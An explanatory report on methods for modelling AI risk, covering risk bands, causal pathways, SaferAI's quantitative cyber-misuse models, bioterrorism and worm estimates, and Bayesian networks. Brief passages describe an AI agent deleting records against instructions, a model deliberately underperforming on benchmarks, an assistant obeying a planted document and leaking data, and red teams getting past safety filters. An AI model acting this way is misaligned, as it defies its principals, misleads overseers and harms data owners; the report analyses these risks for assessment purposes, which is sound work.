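Most pathways are longer than this one. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a summary on the project's website, acknowledges that the full route between source and harm is often "uncertain or unknowable". It presents working from both ends as a way to learn something useful even when the steps between them are unknown. However, a team may mistake a plausible link between the two ends for a finding.

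### How a risk spreads

The 26 propagation operators, which fall into seven groups, describe how a risk grows or changes as it moves through society. "Accumulation" means small harms add up to a large one. "Correlation" covers harms that arise because many users or copies of a system make the same decisions. "Entrainment" means people or institutions come to depend on the system and keep using it.

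In one healthcare example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. The harm builds up as more patients use the system and spreads as other hospitals adopt similar models. Doctors then change how they work to suit the system, and eventually a whole group of patients receives worse care than before. Testing one diagnosis at a time would show only a slight bias.

Some operators correspond to simple calculations. "Accrual" applies to events that are unlikely in any short period but become likely over a longer one. If each use of a system causes an injury with probability p, the probability of at least one injury in n independent uses is

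1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each use has a probability of p = 0.0001 of causing an injury, ten uses will almost certainly cause none, but the probability of at least one injury in 10,000 uses is about 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they can be correlated. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, one faulty update can injure patients in all of them on the same day, much as one stuck gauge can disable two barriers.

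Most of the other operators have no such formula. For the steps that pass through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mainly on structured expert judgement, supported by any comparable past events. The operators are therefore more like a checklist than mathematical operators, and two assessors could apply the same one and reach very different figures.

### Severity and likelihood bands

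Assessors do not give a scenario an exact probability. They place it in a band, because an estimate such as 3.7 per cent would suggest more knowledge than anybody has. To find the band, they split the scenario into steps and combine the conditional probability of each. In a simple case of misuse,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Each of the nine likelihood bands applies to a fixed period, such as one or five years. The top band runs from certainty to 1 in 10, and each of the next seven covers a factor of ten, down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest band covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. No band covers the range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

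Severity has six bands, which the framework defines in terms of deaths, money, lost jobs and several other kinds of damage.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

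The limits on deaths come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the result: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The bands therefore get wider towards the top, from a factor of 35 in the second to about 140 in the fifth. In bands 1, 2, 3 and 5, each death corresponds to $10 million of damage, so the $40 billion in band 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion.

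The spreadsheet then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are five of its nine rows:

| Likelihood in the period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
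| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Invented figures can show how an assessor might place the planted document in a probability band, which Wisakanto and colleagues do not do. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 probability of getting such a document into a company's assistant within a year. Suppose also that the assistant then follows the instructions with probability 0.3 and that, if it does, the company's filters fail to stop the outgoing data with probability 0.5. The probability of a leak is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, which falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If the leak costs $15 million, the severity is 1 and the risk level is 4.

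The 0.3 might come from a red team, a group of testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues discuss a similar case where testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts. They would treat that result as only partial evidence for one step of the pathway, because real attackers may work under different conditions.

Now suppose a hundred companies use the same assistant and the attacker strikes them all at once, with the same probability of success. The damage rises a hundredfold to $1.5 billion, which is severity 2, but the risk level rises only from 4 to 5.

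Risks at the same level can also differ greatly in expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 700 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 500 million are both at level 7, but the expected number of deaths is 70 for the first and 5,000 for the second. Like risk priority numbers, the levels give only a rough order of priority. There may still be good reasons to treat the two risks alike, for example because the small probability is much less certain.

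### What the report card shows and hides

The result is a report card with the highest risk level in each of the ten groups and the highest level overall. It shows the assessors' first pass separately from any later analysis of interactions or propagation. A chart can also group the scenarios by the kind of social damage they cause, such as economic collapse or the failure of critical infrastructure. The card comes with a table of how many scenarios fall in each combination of bands and a log of the reasoning behind every estimate.

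Reporting the highest level prevents a serious scenario from being hidden by an average, but it ignores the combined risk of all the scenarios. For example, if there are a hundred independent scenarios of severity 4, each with a probability of 0.002, then each is at level 6 and the card shows a 6. But the probability that at least one happens is about 18 per cent, which would put severity 4 at level 8.

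The way teams settle disagreements can also push the result upward. Each member first makes an independent estimate, and if these differ widely, the team compares the assumptions behind them. If members still disagree, the framework uses the highest well-argued estimate to avoid understating the risk. But when estimates scatter around the true value, the highest tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the size of the team. A system assessed by ten people could therefore look more dangerous than the same system assessed by three.

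The framework's designers are open about most of its limits. They say that:

- people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart;
- nobody can properly check an estimate for an event that has never happened;
- examples meant to help assessors may fix their attention on familiar hazards;
- different teams may not get the same result;
- a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise, and outsiders often lack access to the systems they are assessing;
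- an assessor with a stake in the result could badly distort it.

In their own comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high for covering threats to society but low for enforcing objectivity.

The main direct evidence for the framework is feedback from reviewers in high-risk industries, who liked the division into steps, the written record of uncertainty and the tracing in both directions. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before an assessment begins. This feedback suggests that practitioners find the framework sensible, but testing whether it helps people find more hazards would require an experiment.

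### Pathways for six catastrophic risks

A much simpler scheme has three parts: a hazard, an event and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies it to six widely discussed risks.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
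| Cyber offence | A model with offensive capabilities | A cyber attack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains, or international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes weapons | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
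| Geopolitical risk | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | War |

Each risk also has a flowchart of one possible scenario. The environmental one runs as follows:

1. Demand for AI grows.
2. Companies build more energy-intensive data centres to meet it.
3. The data centres draw on carbon-intensive sources of energy.
4. Carbon emissions rise.
5. The environment suffers, including in places where few people use AI.

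The flowchart shows where people could intervene. More efficient training and better data centres would reduce energy demand, clean energy would break the chain at the third step, and carbon removal would limit the damage after the fourth. AI developers control only the first of these interventions. Tests of a model's capabilities would not detect this risk.

The three-part division works best for misuse, where someone uses a capability at a particular moment. It fits the later rows of the table less well. Chin acknowledges that environmental harm builds up continuously, without a single triggering event, and that the hazard behind a war is hard to identify. The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and Chin notes that people who worry about this risk rarely describe concrete steps. They argue instead that a misaligned superintelligence would find a way.

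Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it affects people outside the activity, because the answers suggest different remedies. Checking customers' identities may help against deliberate misuse but not against accidents. These classifications are hard to apply consistently. For example, Chin's discussion of gradual loss of control leaves open whether it involves competent systems and whether it is a direct effect of AI, but the summary table lists it as involving competent systems and as a direct effect.

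Each flowchart covers a single scenario and has no probabilities. It can help a policymaker see where to intervene, but comparing the sizes of different risks requires quantified scenario models.

### Environment, threat source and capability

In PRA for AI, an attacker enters partway along the pathway, often through an operator such as "targeted misuse". In Chin's scheme, the attacker appears only in the flowcharts. Neither has a separate category for attackers. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, instead describes a risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible.

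In a fraud, the threat source might be a criminal gang, the capability fluent writing, and the environment an app that can message strangers. Removing any one of these stops the scenario, as in the source-pathway-receptor test for contaminated land. A developer who cannot make a model worse at writing can still change the environment by limiting how many messages the app sends.

Like hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the three terms do not give the order of events, so analysts still need a causal chain to estimate the risk. Analysts could also apply "threat source" too broadly. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, nobody is threatening the patient, and an analyst who looks for a culprit may overlook a simple error.

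### Storing the parts as linked entries

Written reports usually describe each risk in a paragraph, which a computer cannot easily search or compare with others. An ontology solves this by defining the kinds of things that exist in a field and the relations between them. AIRO, an ontology for the risks of AI systems under the European Union's AI Act, records a risk's source, event and consequence as separate, linked entries. An analyst can then find every consequence of a given source, or work backward from a consequence to all its sources.

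Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) add probabilities to linked entries in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*. Their model stores each part of a risk as a separate fact in ProbLog, a programming language that can attach a probability to a statement, though it is not a full ontology. In a recruitment example, an AI system scores job applicants. The hazard is that it rejects a candidate. Poor training causes the hazard, and an error in labelling the data causes the poor training. Separate entries record the applicants' ethnicity as a vulnerability and their legal protections as an exposure. A short rule lets the computer follow the links from one entry to the next.

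A linked database makes shared causes easier to see than a written list does. If the same labelling error causes both unfair hiring and unfair lending, a list may describe it twice in different words. The database records the error once and links it to both harms, so an analyst can see that fixing it would help with both.

Fumagalli and colleagues filled the database by using a small language model to extract entries from news reports of AI incidents. They chose the model from three candidates by comparing their output with 100 hand-labelled reports. The probabilities come from counting how often things appear together in the news reports.

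The model's probabilities describe how news reports were distributed across risk levels, not how likely harm is. The model links facial recognition to "unacceptable" risk with a probability of 0.333, to "minimal" risk with the same probability, and to each of the two levels in between with a probability of about 0.167. Such fractions could come from as few as six reports. More reports would not turn them into probabilities of harm, because journalists write more about unusual and shocking cases than about routine ones. Fumagalli and colleagues recognise that biased news could undermine their results and offer the model as a demonstration.

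Fumagalli and colleagues write the formula for the links as the probability of a source given its target, but they divide by the number of reports that mention the source, which gives the probability of the target given the source. Suppose 20 reports mention labelling errors, 60 mention poor training and 15 mention both. The formula gives 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, the share of reports on labelling errors that also mention poor training. The share of reports on poor training that also mention labelling errors is only 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25. An analyst who confused the two would greatly overestimate how much of the poor training came from labelling errors.

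Entries can also be in the wrong place even when they are separate. The recruitment example records rejection as the hazard, but for the applicant it is the harm.

### When a list mixes sources, pathways and consequences

Most published lists of AI risks are not chains, and many put different parts of a chain side by side. One comes from André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, whose 2022 list of AI "sources of risk" is summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025). It includes these three entries:

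| Entry | Most natural place in a chain |
|---|---|
| System hardware | Source: a faulty component can start a failure |
| Degree of automation and control | Pathway: it affects whether a person can step in |
| Privacy | Consequence: its loss is a harm |

Suppose a faulty memory chip makes a hospital's AI system send records to the wrong patients, and nobody checks the messages first. This one incident belongs under all three entries. Steimers and Schneider may use "privacy" to mean weak protection of data, which is a source, but the word is ambiguous, and two assessors could easily read it differently.

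Mixed lists are harmless as reminders of what to think about. They cause errors when somebody rates each entry and adds up the results. Chin cites a list of frontier AI risks with three headings: misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Misuse is a way for a harm to begin, loss of control is an event on the way, and societal harms are consequences. With invented figures for the expected loss each year, the double counting looks like this:

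| Scenario | Actual loss | Under "misuse" | Under "loss of control" | Under "societal harms" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to defraud the public | $4 million | $4 million | – | $4 million |
| An AI agent deletes public records against instructions | $1 million | – | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects qualified people | $3 million | – | – | $3 million |
| Total | $8 million | $4 million | $1 million | $8 million |

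The three headings add up to $13 million, although the expected loss is only $8 million. The total also overstates the benefit of safeguards. A measure that halved the fraud would save $2 million but lower the total by $4 million.

A count of entries can mislead in the same way. If a list has ten entries about privacy and one about weapons, this may only mean that it describes privacy in more detail.

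The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many published lists. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. This separates a deliberate fraud from an accident even if the original list puts both under "societal harms". But the taxonomy describes only how a risk begins. An entry such as "loss of privacy" has no clear cause to classify, and two entries with the same cause may describe the same scenario or completely different ones.

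Schemes built around causal chains can also mix causes with consequences. The propagation operators in PRA for AI include "malfunction", which starts a scenario, "accumulation", which makes a harm grow, and "economic effect", which is a consequence. Assessors who have already recorded a financial loss as the endpoint might apply "economic effect" and create a second scenario for the same loss. The duplicate would inflate the count of scenarios, but it would not raise the overall result unless assessors rated it higher than the original, because the report card uses the highest level instead of a sum.

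An analyst can avoid double counting by writing out each scenario once, from source to consequence, and adding up only the scenarios. The analyst can still group them by source for the developer and by consequence for the regulator. A fraud scenario, for example, would appear in both groupings but count only once in the total.

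## Putting numbers on the steps of a pathway

To compare a scenario with other risks, or with a limit that a regulator has set, an analyst needs to estimate how much harm it will cause. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, has developed a method for doing this for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
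2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose measurements of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change the quantities.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

The aim is to measure the effect of uplift, the increase in success, speed or scale that people gain by using AI.

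### The formula for expected harm

For deliberate misuse, the method uses four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success.

An attempt succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. The probability of success is therefore the product of the conditional probabilities of the steps,

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

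where P(s₂ | s₁) is the probability that the second step succeeds once the first has.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 criminals each try to defraud 10 companies a year. They must get a reply from an employee, win the employee's trust, obtain a payment and move the money before the bank blocks it. These steps succeed with probability 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.03. Of the 1,000 attempts a year, 30 succeed, and at $200,000 each the expected loss is $6 million. Now suppose AI attracts another 50 criminals, lets each criminal make 12 attempts a year, and raises the probability of winning the employee's trust from 0.4 to 0.6.

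| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per criminal each year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 0.03 | 0.045 | 1.5 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 |
| Expected annual loss | $6 million | $16.2 million | 2.7 |

The 2.7-fold rise is the product of the separate rises, 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5. An analyst who studied each change on its own and added up the effects would underestimate the rise. The extra criminals alone would add $3 million, the extra attempts $1.2 million and the greater trust $3 million, for a sum of $7.2 million. The three changes together add $10.2 million, because the new criminals also make more attempts and succeed more often.

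The formula also limits how much AI can increase the loss by improving any one step. Raising a step's probability of success from 0.5 to 1 would double the loss, and raising it from 0.3 to 1 would more than triple it. SaferAI therefore did not ask its cyber experts about uplift at steps with a baseline above 0.85, where even certain success would raise the loss by less than a fifth.

### Scenarios and baselines

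SaferAI's researchers describe each cyber scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Combining their lists of each gave 560 scenarios. They removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and preferred attacks that have often happened before. Murray and colleagues accept that this biases the selection towards familiar scenarios, but think the bias is tolerable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

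The baseline comes from past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and an expert in the field then reviews it. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities after changing three of them and the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, and he might not have noticed smaller ones.

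Some scenarios have no useful baseline. If nobody has ever attempted a certain kind of attack, the baseline is zero, and an analyst cannot say how many times larger the risk has become. The analyst must instead estimate the number of attackers and attempts without any past cases to draw on.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The best evidence of uplift would come from experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These experiments are expensive and soon go out of date, so SaferAI relies on benchmarks, which developers can run cheaply on each new model. An analyst assigns a relevant benchmark to each factor, ranks its tasks by difficulty and picks about five of them. Experts then estimate the factor, assuming that a given task is the hardest one the AI can solve. This means the AI succeeds at that task more than nine times in ten, can also do the easier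 tasks, and usually fails at harder ones.

For the second step of the fraud, an expert might put the probability of winning an employee's trust at 0.45 if the AI can solve only the easiest task, 0.6 if it can solve the third, and 0.75 if it can solve them all. The answers form a curve. When a new model comes out, an analyst can test it and read the probability off the curve without asking the experts again.

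However, real models do not always solve tasks in order, and one that solves the fourth task but fails the second has no exact place on the curve. The curve also depends on experts seeing a connection between the benchmark and the step. One of the method's developers reported, in a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that some experts thought a task had little relevance to the step they were estimating. The developer thought the approach's main limitation was probably its reliance on two cyber benchmarks.

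SaferAI gathers the estimates by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. For every factor and every level of ability, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts first work alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question.

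### Monte Carlo simulation

By this stage, the analyst has a range for every factor. Multiplying all the highest values would give an unrealistically high loss, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their maximum at once. Multiplying the best guesses would hide the uncertainty and often give too low a figure.

To see why, suppose the curve that fits an expert's answers about the number of criminals runs from 50 to 300, with its peak at 100. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is

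μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Here the mean is (50 + 400 + 300) / 6 = 125. The best guess of 100 criminals gives an expected loss of $6 million, but the mean of 125 gives $7.5 million, because the number could turn out much higher than 100 but not much lower. For probabilities, SaferAI uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1.

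SaferAI combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, as the NRC team did with its failure rates. In each repetition, the computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves. One repetition might give 140 criminals, 9 attempts each, a success probability of 0.025 and a loss of $180,000 per success, which multiply to $5.67 million in losses. From thousands of such results, the analyst can calculate the average and the range containing the middle half, and see which factor contributes most to the spread.

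Drawing every value from the same expert preserves the connections between that expert's opinions. Someone who expects AI to attract many criminals may also expect it to make them more successful, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that link. But averaging the results can hide disagreement between experts. If one expert's answers imply a loss of about $2 million and another's imply about $50 million, the average is $26 million, which doesn't match either expert's view.

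The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, but it doesn't include random variation from year to year. Suppose everybody agrees that a certain attack happens once a century on average and costs $1 billion. The expected loss is then $10 million a year with no spread, although no single year will bring a loss of $10 million. To estimate the chance of losing more than $500 million in a year, a regulator needs a further simulation in which attacks occur at random. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably underestimates risks where a few rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately.

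### Nine models of cyber attacks

The largest application of the method so far is to cyber crime and espionage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, flooding a website with traffic, ransomware attacks on small and on large companies, and sabotage of small and of large electricity networks. They took the steps of each attack from the 14 broad stages in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining access to a network or removing data from it, and measured all harm in dollars.

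The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. It has ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates, then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities mostly agreed with the human panel's, but their predicted increases in total risk were much smaller.

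The researchers measured ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level matches the best published results in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The higher level is a system that can reliably do every task in both. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the lower level no longer describes the best AI available.

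| Quantity | Estimate with the AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Total expected loss | Higher in seven scenarios, lower for espionage and for ransomware against large companies |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | Higher in seven scenarios, but not for data theft or espionage |
| Number of attacks | Largest increases for invoice fraud and data theft, lower for espionage |

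Invoice fraud had the largest increase in total loss because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails. The estimated losses were significantly higher still with AI that could do every benchmark task. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

The team also calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to the change. When factors are multiplied together, logarithms can separate their contributions, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In the fraud example, ln 1.5 + ln 1.2 + ln 1.5 = ln 2.7, so the extra criminals account for 41 per cent of the rise, the extra attempts for 18 per cent and the higher success rate for 41 per cent. No factor was the most important in all nine cyber models, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the most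 important in any of them. Capability tests mostly concern the probability of success, so an assessor who looked only at that probability would miss much of the estimated effect.

The two decreases are suspicious. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools could slow down a skilled attacker, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found a fault in the estimates. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline number of attackers runs from 50 to 300 with a peak at 100, as before, and the new range runs from 90 to 130 with a peak at 110. The best guess has risen by 10 per cent, but the mean has fallen from 125 to 110. The model would then show a lower risk even though every expert thought AI would bring in more attackers.

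The human experts had lapses too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. An expert whose answer is far from everybody else's should arguably be less certain of it. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the expert's distance from the group's average was as high as 0.8 for some experts but as low as 0.08 for others.

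The models also leave out some important influences. Defenders in the models do not respond to the new attacks, so the estimates are too high if companies improve their security. Attackers in the models have unrestricted access to the AI, although its developer may have trained it to refuse their requests. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get past such safeguards. In the fraud example, a probability of one in five would cut the expected increase from $10.2 million to about $2 million. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to invoice fraud, the scenario with the largest estimated increase.

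For these reasons, the team advises against using the exact figures to make decisions. It publishes them so that other experts can say which numbers they would change.

### Biological attacks and computer worms

In biology, analysts don't have thousands of past attacks from which to build a baseline. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because even after 30 years without an attack, the annual probability could still be nearly 10 per cent. At that rate, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attacks in 30 years.

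Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates how a hypothetical capability test result would change the risk of an attack. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, Righetti supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become.

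How much a ten-point uplift adds to the risk depends on the starting level. In an invented example, if 1 per cent of students could do the work unaided, AI would raise the share to 11 per cent and multiply the number of capable people by eleven. If 40 per cent could already do it, the number would rise by only a quarter. Suppose that without AI the epidemic has an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 and would kill a million people, for an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. If the probability grows in line with the number of capable people, the toll becomes 110 deaths a year in the first case and 12.5 in the second. A developer's report of an uplift of "ten percentage points" is therefore not enough to estimate the risk without the starting level.

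The probability may also not grow in proportion to the number of capable people. Very few students want to start an epidemic, and those who do may differ from the rest in skill, patience and money. An uplift study measures what volunteers can do, so the analyst must estimate separately how many people would try.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explicitly accounts for attackers' intentions. It divides the risk from worms, which are programs that spread from one machine to another by themselves, into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It combines this model with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. The respondents considered a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the kind of attack code that only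 elite teams can write now.

Under that assumption, the median estimate of the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI concludes that the extra damage from data-destroying worms would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

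These figures are conditional, like Righetti's. They estimate the harm if AI reaches a certain level, so calculating the expected harm requires multiplying them by the probability that it does. GovAI points out that the survey took place in 2025, before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Respondents may therefore now think AI is more likely to reach that level than they did then.

### When steps succeed or fail together

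An estimate for a whole pathway can be badly wrong even if the probability of every step is right. Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds with probability 0.5, which is 16 times as high.

Dependence between steps matters in practice for AI risk, because an attacker may use the same system at every step. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is useful for one part of an attack is likely to be useful for the others. They add that most current risk models still assume independence. Touzet and colleagues likewise found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. The problem resembles common-cause failure, except that the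 shared cause defeats the defenders' barriers by strengthening the attacker.

Most real cases lie between the two extremes. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is good at this kind of work. If it is, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and if it is not, each succeeds with probability 0.2. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds with probability

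0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.164,

which is five times the figure for independent steps.

Conditional probabilities deal with this correctly. Once the first step has succeeded, the AI is probably good, so the second step has a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. The third, fourth and fifth have probabilities of about 0.76, 0.79 and 0.80, and multiplying all five gives 0.164 again. But an expert asked about the fifth step may forget to assume that the first four have succeeded and answer 0.5.

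SaferAI asks its experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. This works if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, since the success of the fourth step then implies the success of the first three. If the steps can succeed separately, the estimates leave out some information. In the example, every step after the first would have a probability of 0.68, and the whole attack would have a probability of about 0.107, roughly a third too low.

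The four main factors can also depend on one another. More criminals may attempt a fraud when it is more likely to work, a link that Murray and colleagues say they do not measure. Suppose AI will multiply the number of attempts by either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the success rate by either 1 or 3, also with equal probability. Each multiplier averages 2, so an analyst who treats them as independent expects harm to quadruple. If they always rise together, harm is multiplied by either 1 or 9, which averages 5.

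Measuring every such link becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Experts would find most of these correlations hard to estimate, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the added uncertainty could outweigh the benefit of including them.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence between variables without listing every pair. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the five-step attack, one variable is whether the AI is good at the work, and an arrow runs from it to each step. Eleven probabilities then describe the whole system, one that the AI is good at the work and two for each step, for when it is and when it isn't.

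Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. If investigators learn that an attacker completed the first step, the probability that the AI is good at the work rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the estimates for all the other steps rise with it. A benchmark result, a report of a real attack or a red-team test can update the estimates in the same way.

SaferAI's nine cyber models are simple networks of this kind, with the benchmark scores at the top. A better score can raise the probabilities of many steps at once, which captures some of the dependence between them. A misleadingly low score, such as one from an AI system that deliberately performed badly, would also lower all these estimates together.

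Jackson and colleagues have separately proposed a network for setting risk thresholds. They describe it as representing the conditions that together determine whether the threat from AI-enabled cyber attacks has crossed a threshold that matters to a government, rather than following one attack from beginning to end. The output is a probability that can trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

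Unlike SaferAI's cyber models, this network includes defences as separate variables, so an analyst could ask how the result would change if most companies installed security updates faster, or if attackers gained a new ability while defenders stayed the same. It can also represent different kinds of uncertainty separately, so a critic can see whether a high estimate comes from strong evidence or from a lack of it.

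The drawback is the size of the probability tables. A variable with k yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 2ᵏ combinations, so three causes need 8 probabilities, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. If each of five causes has four levels instead of two, the table has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows. Many of these rows describe combinations that no expert has seen, such as a poorly funded attacker with an excellent AI system facing a well-defended target whose staff are untrained.

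One way to shrink the tables is to assume that each cause acts separately. If an attacker can enter a network by either of two routes, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. With this rule, ten causes need only ten numbers. But the rule reintroduces an assumption of independence, which may be wrong if the same security team guards both routes.

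Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, such as when attacks lead companies to improve their defences and attackers then change their methods. An analyst can represent such a loop by copying the network for each month or year, with arrows from one copy to the next, but each copy adds more probabilities to estimate.

### How detailed a model should be

Risk modelers disagree about how finely to divide a scenario. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller parts are often easier to estimate because an expert has to keep fewer things in mind. A detailed model also shows which step limits the attacker, and therefore where a safeguard would help most. Since a benchmark usually tests a narrow skill, analysts can match it to a narrow step more easily than to a whole attack.

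They also describe disadvantages of splitting a step into separate methods. An expert who knows how often a certain kind of attacker gets into company networks can estimate the step's probability directly, without knowing how each attacker did it. If the analyst splits the step, any method missing from the list is left out of the estimate. In the example above, a model that included only the 0.3 route would give 0.3 instead of 0.44. Experts may also imagine different versions of the attack, in which case their combined answers describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

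SaferAI compromises by splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but stopping where data exist for the whole step and not for its parts. The team also leaves out steps that an attack could succeed without. For the cyber models, it chose not to draw a detailed tree for a typical company network because networks vary too much, data on particular set-ups are scarce, and the tree could have required too many estimates to manage.

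Many of the 22 experts at the 2026 workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that even this much complexity was worthwhile with the data now available. They generally agreed that a model should show a causal sequence from hazard to harm, but they worried that each additional part needs a number and that many of these numbers would be little better than guesses. A detailed model could then look precise even though small changes in its assumptions would change its result widely. If experts overestimate each step by 20 per cent, for example, four steps make the final figure about twice as high as it should be, and ten steps make it about six times as high.

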